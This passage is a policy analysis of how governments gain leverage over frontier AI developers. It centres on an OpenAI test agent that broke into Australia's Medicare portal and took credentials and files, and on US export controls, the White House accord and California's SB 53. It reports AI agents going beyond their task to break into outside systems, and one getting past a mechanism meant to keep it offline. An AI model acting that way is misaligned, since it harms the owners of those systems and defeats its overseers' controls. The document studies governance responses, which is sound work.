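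Onwurah was also worried about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In 2025 he had written the government's plan for expanding AI, which proposed special zones for data centres. Onwurah called the two positions "a clear conflict of interest", though her letter does not allege that Clifford favoured Anthropic in any decision. Still, a government that relies on a small circle of experts will find it harder to bargain with a company that hires them.

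### Why the dependence often runs the other way

Host governments often need the developers more than the developers need them. Australian officials said this openly at a parliamentary hearing on 18 September 2026, five days before the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

Abigail Bradshaw heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. She said the agency could use the most advanced models, but that its access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Chris Crozier, the defence department's AI chief, did not want the armed forces to depend on a foreign system that "someone can have a bad day and turn … off". This was a realistic fear after the American order of June.

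According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), government bodies wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia so that the country would gain "access and influence". Bradshaw suggested that companies could be required to give the government early access to new models. At the time, her agency learned about misbehaving AI agents mostly from the press and from what companies chose to tell it.

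If OpenAI trained a model in Sydney, Australian officials could inspect the site and question the people running it, but Australia would first have to persuade OpenAI to come. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the hearing that copyright law was the companies' "key concern". The government was considering letting them train on copyrighted Australian material, but requiring them to sign payment deals with a substantial number of rights holders. This would be a major concession, and many Australian artists opposed it.

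The government had not made safety part of its public plans for data centres either. The day before the hearing, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) announced a consultation on AI training and large data centres. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) listed energy, water, local communities, skills and which data centres the requirements should cover, but not model testing or incident reporting. The department wanted Australia to be "an attractive destination for investment".

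The breach did not change this strategy much. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the government ordered because of the breach, recommends that Australia keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work there "to maximise leverage". By Vernon's reasoning, Australia would gain that leverage mostly after the companies had built something expensive. If Australia relaxes its copyright law before setting safety conditions, it will have given away one of the few things the companies clearly want.

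### OpenAI's business in Australia

OpenAI had substantial business interests to protect in Australia by the time of the breach. In December 2025 it launched "OpenAI for Australia", its first national programme in the Asia-Pacific region, to support local computing infrastructure, AI skills training and start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). It also signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian company NextDC for a data centre in Sydney worth about A$7 billion.

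OpenAI had also opened a Sydney office. Technology Decisions' *OpenAI opens Australian office* lists customers including Commonwealth Bank, the supermarket chain Coles, Virgin Australia and La Trobe University. Australia was among OpenAI's ten largest markets for paid subscriptions, and weekly ChatGPT users there had more than doubled in a year, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call*.

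OpenAI had been lobbying too. Capital Brief reported that a large delegation had come to Australia with an "Economic Blueprint" recommending tax breaks for AI. It cited research claiming that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030.

These interests made good relations with the Australian government valuable to OpenAI. They also meant that Australian banks, shops and universities would suffer if the government restricted OpenAI's services.

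### The breach of the Medicare portal

The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of a public product. During an evaluation, OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system run by the government agency Services Australia.

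The agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate health statistics, and wrote files to the server, according to OpenAI's statement in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

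Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact chronology based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. The table adds the public events that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI's security team identifies the breach during a review of past training and test runs |
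| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public in New York |
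| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and announces its promises to Australia |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

OpenAI held the information for about a month before sending the email. It later said it had wanted to give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). But the email was wrong on an important point. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and 19 days later OpenAI said publicly that the model had accessed them.

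The number of websites involved is also unclear. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said on 24 September that the only confirmed unauthorised access was to the Medicare portal, and that the agent had used public information from three other bodies in a normal way (TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026)). By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state websites.

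Australia relied on OpenAI even to learn of the breach. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email. The government could be angry about the delay, but it also had to hope that the next company involved in a breach would report it.

### Which Australian laws applied

Albanese said there would "be legal consequences", Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. Those consequences are still unclear. In November, Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

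The most obvious law to prosecute under is the federal Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. The offence can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so OpenAI's location is not a complete defence. Intention would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor must show that the accused intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI asked a model to research medical spending, and the model found a way to access the data.

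A company can sometimes have the necessary intention under Australian law if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor might therefore argue that OpenAI had released powerful agents onto the internet without adequate controls, knowing what could happen. This would be a new kind of case, and OpenAI could reply that it had not expected this model to attack a government server.

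Australia's reporting laws fitted the breach no better. The privacy law requires an organisation to give notice when it loses control of personal information it holds. Services Australia was the holder in this case, and investigators found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information. The critical infrastructure law requires operators of services such as power grids and hospitals to report cyberattacks on their own systems, but it does not require an AI company to report that its model has attacked someone else's. OpenAI's delay may well have been legal, which helps to explain why the government concentrated on changing the law.

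### What the government asked for and what OpenAI promised

Albanese called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before making the breach public. He expressed "extreme concern" and complained that the company had told the government far too late and in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). The government wanted prompt notice through proper channels. It did not publicly demand compensation or threaten to cancel a contract.

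OpenAI responded six days after the announcement with a blog post titled "How we will do better for Australia". The company apologised and offered the affected agencies dedicated support. It also promised to help pay for stronger cyber defences in government and industry, and to set up an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents.

The money was to come from a global fund of US$1 billion. OpenAI did not say how much Australia would get, so it could give the country a large grant or almost nothing without breaking its promise.

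Kwon flew from the United States to appear at the parliamentary inquiry, but Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised again and made more practical promises. He said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and add monitoring while it trained new models (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He also said that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

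Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 specialised processors for it. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

### What has followed

The inquiry's committee, which had members from both main parties, sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). India and France did not attach this kind of condition to their investments.

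On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large fines. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would have to manage serious risks, publish their safety plans, let outside experts test their systems, and quickly report hacks and other serious incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent tests.

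The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including one to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by adding a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply when a company developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. A prosecutor would then no longer need to show that OpenAI had intended a break-in.

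This offence could be more useful than many of the other duties. The agent in June was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing for its own purposes. A law that applied only to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it, just as the research exemption may protect OpenAI from the European Commission. Australia would still need a way to enforce a penalty, which it has through OpenAI's local business.

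None of this is law yet. The government intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. The committee's final report, published in late November, contains more than 40 recommendations for the government, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people who can test the models. The question is fair, since Britain needed several years and a lot of money to build its own team.

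OpenAI has apologised, testified and at least begun to set up the task force that the rapid review urges the government to work with. No public information yet shows how much money, if any, has reached Australian agencies.

### What produced the concessions

Publicity best explains OpenAI's apology and its offers to Australia. On 10 September the company emailed a general inbox and offered a briefing, then made no public statement about the breach for 13 days. Within two weeks of Albanese's announcement, it had apologised twice, promised money, set up a task force and sent a senior executive to Australia. The facts of the breach had barely changed in that time, but they had become widely known.

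A government that uses publicity to put pressure on a company may have to admit its own failures too. The tabled messages show that staff feared OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready. Services Australia had run a vulnerable portal, missed the intrusion and taken a day and a half to notice the email.

OpenAI's wider reputation must also have mattered a lot. The company was already under pressure over Hugging Face, including from a US senator who wanted answers from Altman by 1 October. On 23 September, the day Albanese spoke in New York, Altman was also there, addressing the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. A government website was a more serious target than a technology company, and other governments would have noticed if OpenAI had seemed indifferent to Australia.

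Pressure at home and the Hugging Face breach explain the most important technical changes better than pressure from Australia does. OpenAI said it had blocked live internet access in the relevant research environments and increased its monitoring because of the breach. It had found the Australian incidents in a review prompted by the same breach. Albanese did not cause these measures, though he may have made it harder for the company to relax them later.

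Legal exposure probably mattered less. OpenAI's lawyers would have taken a prime minister's promise of legal consequences seriously, but a public apology is an odd response from a company that mainly fears prosecution. OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting is weak evidence of its motives, since Australia was already considering such a rule and the EU already had one. Anthropic also welcomed the idea, although it had found no breach of an Australian government system.

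There is no public evidence that the government used contracts as leverage, but the prospect of future business may have influenced OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) noted that data-centre approvals came under closer scrutiny after the breach. OpenAI also needed public support to build, and had little to begin with. In a survey the previous month, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Kwon's visit makes sense as an attempt to protect a growing business, even if nobody in government had threatened it.

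Most of what OpenAI offered also required little of the company. An apology is easy to give, and the task force can only make recommendations. US$500,000 a day is a lot to spend on a review, but OpenAI was reviewing incidents all over the world, not just in Australia. Australia did not get OpenAI to delay a model, admit Australian inspectors or accept a penalty. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its apology, but it gave its own safety tests as the reason.

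### Smaller countries and countries without an incident

Canada also got promises from OpenAI after a scandal. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the press revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's account without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company, and within days it promised to refer more such cases to the police. British Columbia later sued OpenAI. Canada and Australia are wealthy American allies with many paying users, so we cannot infer from these two cases how OpenAI would treat a poorer country.

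A smaller country could probably get an apology if its leader announced a similar breach during the UN General Assembly. It would be less likely to get its own task force or a visit from a top executive. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that Australia "wants OpenAI to be there", so the two should be able to work things out. OpenAI also wanted to be in Australia. It might not make the same effort for a country with few subscribers and no planned data centre.

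The hundred or more other organisations that OpenAI notified would make a useful comparison, but most are not publicly known. Some may have received private help. If they got only an email and an offer of a briefing, as Services Australia did at first, then the public announcement helped Australia a great deal.

A country that hasn't had an incident can still get a company's attention if the company wants to do business there. Anthropic sent its head of safeguards to the same Sydney hearing, along with Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia who now works for the company. Such a country would find it harder to get money or a public promise to change, because a developer would have nothing to apologise for. It has a better chance if it makes a small, specific request while the developer is still waiting for a site or a grid connection. For example, it could ask the developer to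 report any incident affecting the country within 72 hours.

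## What the developers' own governments allow

A home government can cancel what a host government has obtained from a developer. For example, if Australia persuaded OpenAI to report incidents within 72 hours, the US government could forbid the company to share the details. A home government can also ask the company for a similar promise at home, or turn the promise into law. The US federal government and the state of California have between them done all three since September 2025.

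### Early access for Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early. Participation is voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, participating developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", the selected organisations that often receive a model before the public.

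People close to the industry had already softened the order. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. Newsday quotes him as saying he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China and other countries. Lawfare wrote that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly led to the cancellation. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the version Trump finally signed cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary. He also pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

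The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised this arrangement because nobody outside can check the decision. Foreign officials can't see the standard, so they can't tell in advance which models Washington will want to examine first.

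The Lawfare analysis also notes that the security establishment is responsible for the review, rather than the civilian standards office that had run the government's tests of frontier models. That office houses the American counterpart of the British AI Security Institute, so Britain's usual partner no longer had the main role. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the US government, ahead of any other trusted partner. A British test before release would have to wait for the American one or compete with it for the same few weeks.

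Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Anthropic called it an important step and said it looked forward to working with the White House on it.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went only to selected customers.

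Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government's action was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

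The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including people who reached the models through another company's software. A bank in Ohio, for example, might have built Fable 5 into a program that its American and Canadian staff both used. Anthropic instead switched the models off for everyone, though its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

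The action of 12 June was legally separate from the order of 2 June, though it looked like a reversal because the order had ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that a licensing scheme for new models would need a basis in a law passed by Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one without it. But Congress had already passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government restrict exports of sensitive technology and exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The clause that Sacks wanted applied only to the new voluntary scheme and did not change the export powers.

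Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted the controls, as MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after they became unavailable.

### What an agreement with Anthropic would have been worth

Suppose France had signed a contract in May guaranteeing its hospitals the use of Fable 5 for a year. On 12 June Anthropic would have had to break either the contract or American law. Its executives, staff and headquarters are in the United States, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that is obeying a government order. France would therefore not have got the model, though it might have got a refund.

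Running the model in a French data centre wouldn't have helped either, because the order depended on the user's nationality, not the computer's location. No agreement with the company alone, such as the memorandum Anthropic had signed with Britain, could have kept the models available. A government would have needed a prior understanding with Washington or its own copy of the weights, which Anthropic does not hand out.

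Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew much the same lesson. On his way to the G7 summit, he said in Dublin that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

The damage was limited, though. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use slightly weaker models in the meantime. The order may also have made people abroad safer, because if criminals could have used Fable 5 to break into computer networks, a hospital in Lyon was as likely a victim as one in Chicago. The US government got a company to immediately withdraw a model that officials considered dangerous, which no summit host has managed to do. But there is no public sign that allies had a say in the decision, and a future order could stem from a trade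 dispute rather than a safety concern.

### A licence in all but name

OpenAI also limited its next release at the US government's request. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but began instead with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI complied with the request but did not want the government to keep routinely vetting access to new models.

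In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these events together amount to a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen the government take two of Anthropic's models off the market, so in his view it could hardly treat the next request as optional. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His main objection is that the president decides who gets a model, and when, under rules that nobody outside can read.

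The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun to choose which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves.

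Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for the government to agree before releasing the model widely. In one respect the arrangement is worse for foreigners than a real licence. A licensing law would normally have published conditions, a deadline and a way to appeal, and a French official could read it and plan accordingly. The framework that the June order called for was ready by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On the day of the official briefing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details.

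The framework was still secret in October. According to *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's (2026) analysis for Lawfare, outsiders could not find out which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is crucial for a host that relies on testing. Britain lost its early access in September after a White House request and got it back within weeks. If the framework does restrict sharing, a developer could promise a host a test in good faith and then find that it isn't allowed to provide one.

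### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord after a lunch at the White House. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and the other companies sent their chief executive or founder. The US government had recently faced a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into computer systems outside their tests.

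The accord, of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, asks for "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
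2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

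Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirement, and the published accounts mention no penalty or deadline. Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that broke its word would displease a president who can restrict its products, which is a more serious prospect than displeasing the host of a summit.

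Opinions of the accord differed even among those involved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" as models became more powerful.

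The accord also required fairly little new work. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that all six companies already had several of its practices in place. But a control can be in place and still fail. Deutscher notes that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. An outside auditor who tested that mechanism beforehand might have found the weakness.

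### Promises in Washington and in Paris

Six weeks later, President Macron asked companies to sign the Paris Call.

| | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Controls inside the company | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an internal team to check it | A reliable way to halt models, including during training |
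| Outside evaluation | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's own board | The public, for results that are not sensitive |
| Future rules | Laws "may make sense" over time | Compliance with standards that competent national authorities set or recognise |

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only at home. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts, and Microsoft signed only in Paris.

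The promise to Trump on outside evaluation is firmer than the one in the Paris Call because it lacks the Call's qualifying phrases. But each company can choose its own auditor and need not publish the report. A French or Kenyan official would learn more from the Paris Call if the companies kept to it, because the companies agreed in it to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Host governments could try to combine the two commitments by asking Anthropic and OpenAI to publish a summary of the audits they have already promised Washington.

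Google's choice probably had more to do with who was asking than with how burdensome the promises were. Its CEO, Sundar Pichai, was at the White House with the president, whose government had removed two of a rival's models from the market in June. Refusing would have been risky, while staying out of the Paris Call brought some awkward press coverage. The accord also gave no foreign authority a role, whereas the Paris text could be read as a promise to follow French or Dutch standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so the US government evidently had not made it impossible to sign in Paris.

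### American pressure on foreign rules

A home government can also act against a host's laws. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that burdened American technology companies. That August, he threatened countries that kept such measures with higher tariffs and limits on exports of advanced chips. The threat to limit chip exports is especially serious for a country that wants to build its own AI.

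Canada shows how quickly this can work. It had passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments, covering the years since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later the Canadian government announced that it would abandon the tax, and the talks resumed.

The threat that worked against this tax could also work against an AI safety rule. About three-quarters of Canada's exports went to the United States, so the government stood to lose much more from a trade dispute than it could gain from the tax. Canada had already passed the law, and it gave way to the US government rather than to Google or Amazon, which had prepared to pay.

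The EU resisted more successfully when the demand was about AI itself. In April 2025 the American mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code in July, and the legal duties it addresses took effect on schedule in August. The EU later postponed other parts of the AI Act, but many European companies had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

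Pressure can weaken a law even if the host never repeals it. In the earlier example of a rule on training, obeying the rule cost a developer €150 million, and ignoring it cost €400 million if the host enforced it. A developer that sees a 40% chance of enforcement expects to lose €160 million by ignoring the rule, so it obeys. If American threats convince it that the chance is only 20%, the expected loss falls to €80 million and it ignores the rule, even though the law and its fines haven't changed.

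### From the Seoul pledge to Californian law

California, by contrast, has made much of what companies promised abroad legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Seoul pledge, 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
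|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk | Publish a framework explaining how the company assesses such thresholds, and follow it |
| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all" | Describe the part outside evaluators played in a report published no later than the model's release |
| Publish changes to the company's approach, with reasons | Publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
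| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot stay below the thresholds | No equivalent ban |
| No penalty | Up to $1 million for each violation |

The requirement in the second row would have settled much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, Google would have had to publish its safety report by the day of release and describe the evaluators' role in it. British parliamentarians would not have had to argue about whether Google had kept to the spirit of a pledge.

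SB 53 also lets California's attorney general sue a company for breaking a rule in its own published framework. But Anthropic can change a rule before breaking it, provided that it explains why, so the law would not have prevented the February 2026 revision of its framework. The law may even encourage cautious wording, since companies can be sued for breaking the rules they publish.

The law is weaker on accidents. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model meets the definition only if it results in death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal probably would not have counted under that heading. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so an Australian official could not use that law to obtain them.

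There are some signs that the summit pledge helped lead to SB 53. The legislature noted in the law's text that the main developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. Companies that had promised these frameworks in Seoul and then published them could hardly call them impossible to write. One of the three leaders of the expert group whose report shaped the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also attended the Bletchley summit as president of the Carnegie Endowment.

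But in February 2024, three months before the companies signed at the Seoul summit, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required written safety plans and barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it that September, and Wiener later introduced the milder SB 53. Its ideas came from the companies' own frameworks, Californian politics and the summit's hosts. At most, the summit made such frameworks common enough for a legislator to require them.

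The parts of the pledge that became law were mostly things companies were already doing, such as writing a framework and reporting on tests. SB 53 left out the promise to stop, which would burden them most. A host that hopes a pledge will become law should therefore watch whether companies start doing what they promised, because legislators seem to find it much easier to require an existing practice than a new one.

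SB 53 may not last in its present form. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that Congress turn SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, then bar states from making their own. The proposal would also strengthen the federal centre that tests frontier models. Such a law would make the Seoul practices harder to abandon, but Congress could instead block the state laws and pass a weaker national one. The White House accord mentions future laws only as a possibility.

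Foreign governments have no vote on these rules, but they benefit from them. Kenya's government, for example, can also read the framework that OpenAI publishes for California.

### Chinese developers and their government

American laws and pledges have little effect on models from China. The Seoul pledge has not achieved much in China either, since none of its three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) has published the framework it promised, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

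More Chinese companies made promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to have teams responsible for safety, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. METR lists a Carnegie Endowment article describing how these promises mirror the Seoul commitments.

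The resemblance is only partial, because the Chinese text does not require companies to publish thresholds for severe risk or to stop work on a model that reaches one. Still, DeepSeek signed in Beijing but not in Seoul, much as Google signed in Washington but not in Paris. Companies in both countries seem more willing to make promises to a government that has power over them.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, they have required companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This gives the Chinese government a check before release, which neither the EU nor California has. However, much of the assessment concerns political content, discrimination and personal data, and the rules do not cover models offered only to people outside mainland China. The Chinese government could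 use its power over Z.ai to protect people in Brazil, but these rules do not require it to.

A host government can influence a Chinese company that wants customers in its country. South Korea got DeepSeek to change its privacy policy and appoint an agent, although Italy had less success. RANE warned in June that Chinese sales abroad may grow if Washington keeps restricting American models. A German manufacturer that had lost access to Fable 5 overnight might well prefer a Chinese model that it can run on its own computers. If Chinese companies come to depend on such customers, European regulators will have more leverage over them.

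This won't work as well for models that the companies give away. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A host government has chokepoints of its own. It can keep a model off government devices, as Australia did with DeepSeek's products in February 2025, or make local businesses responsible for the models they use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution.

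A French cloud company would obey such a rule, and its customers would be safer, but the rule would not affect a criminal who had downloaded the model to a private computer. Reducing that danger requires persuading the developer to test the model, and perhaps hold it back, before publishing the weights. The Chinese government is much better placed to do this than any host government.

Z.ai and MiniMax promised to publish frameworks and have not done so, which gives host governments an argument they have not yet used. Switzerland could ask both companies to publish them before the Geneva summit. It could also ask Beijing to support the request, since the frameworks would commit the companies to little beyond what they already promised in Seoul, and China has itself signed summit declarations calling for safe AI.

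## Governments acting together

A developer that can ignore a demand from France alone may not be able to ignore the same demand from France, Germany and Japan together. Changing how it trains a model costs about the same however many countries demand the change, but the developer has more business to lose with each country that joins. Governments acting together can also share the cost of testers, and the developer's home government has more trouble retaliating against ten countries than against one.

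### Three markets in place of one

In the earlier example of a French rule on training, obeying the rule everywhere cost a developer €150 million and ignoring it cost an expected €120 million, so the developer ignored it. Now suppose two more countries, with markets as profitable as the French one, adopt the same rule and fines. The profit at stake, R, rises from €300 million to €900 million, and the total fine, F, from €100 million to €300 million. The chance of enforcement, p, stays at 0.3, and the cost of obeying everywhere, G, at €150 million. Ignoring the rule now costs an expected 0.3 × (900 + 300) = €360 million, so the developer's cheapest choice is to obey.

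| Countries with the rule | R + F (€ million) | Expected cost of ignoring it | Cheapest choice | Chance of enforcement above which obeying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 120 | Ignore | 37.5% |
| 2 | 800 | 240 | Obey everywhere | 18.75% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 360 | Obey everywhere | 12.5% |

The developer's total expected loss here is the same whether the three regulators decide together or separately, because the expected losses from each country add up. A group can also succeed with less determined regulators. France alone would have to convince the developer that the chance of enforcement was above 37.5%, but for three countries the threshold is only 12.5%.

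Countries acting together have to ask for the same thing. If France, Germany and Japan each wanted a different change to training, and each change cost €150 million, the developer would decide on each country's rule separately and ignore all three. The slow work on common test methods, such as that of the international network of AI institutes, therefore matters for governments' leverage as well as for science.

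EU governments already act together through one law and one regulator for frontier models, which cover 27 national markets. A wider group would have to include countries such as Canada, Japan or Australia, which share no regulator with the EU or with each other.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Member countries may abandon the rule. If one of the three does, the developer's expected cost of ignoring the rule is still €240 million, so it obeys. The country that left keeps the benefit of safer models, because the developer has changed its training for everyone, and that country may also get a data centre. The other two can reason in the same way. If one of them also leaves, the expected cost falls back to €120 million and the developer stops obeying.

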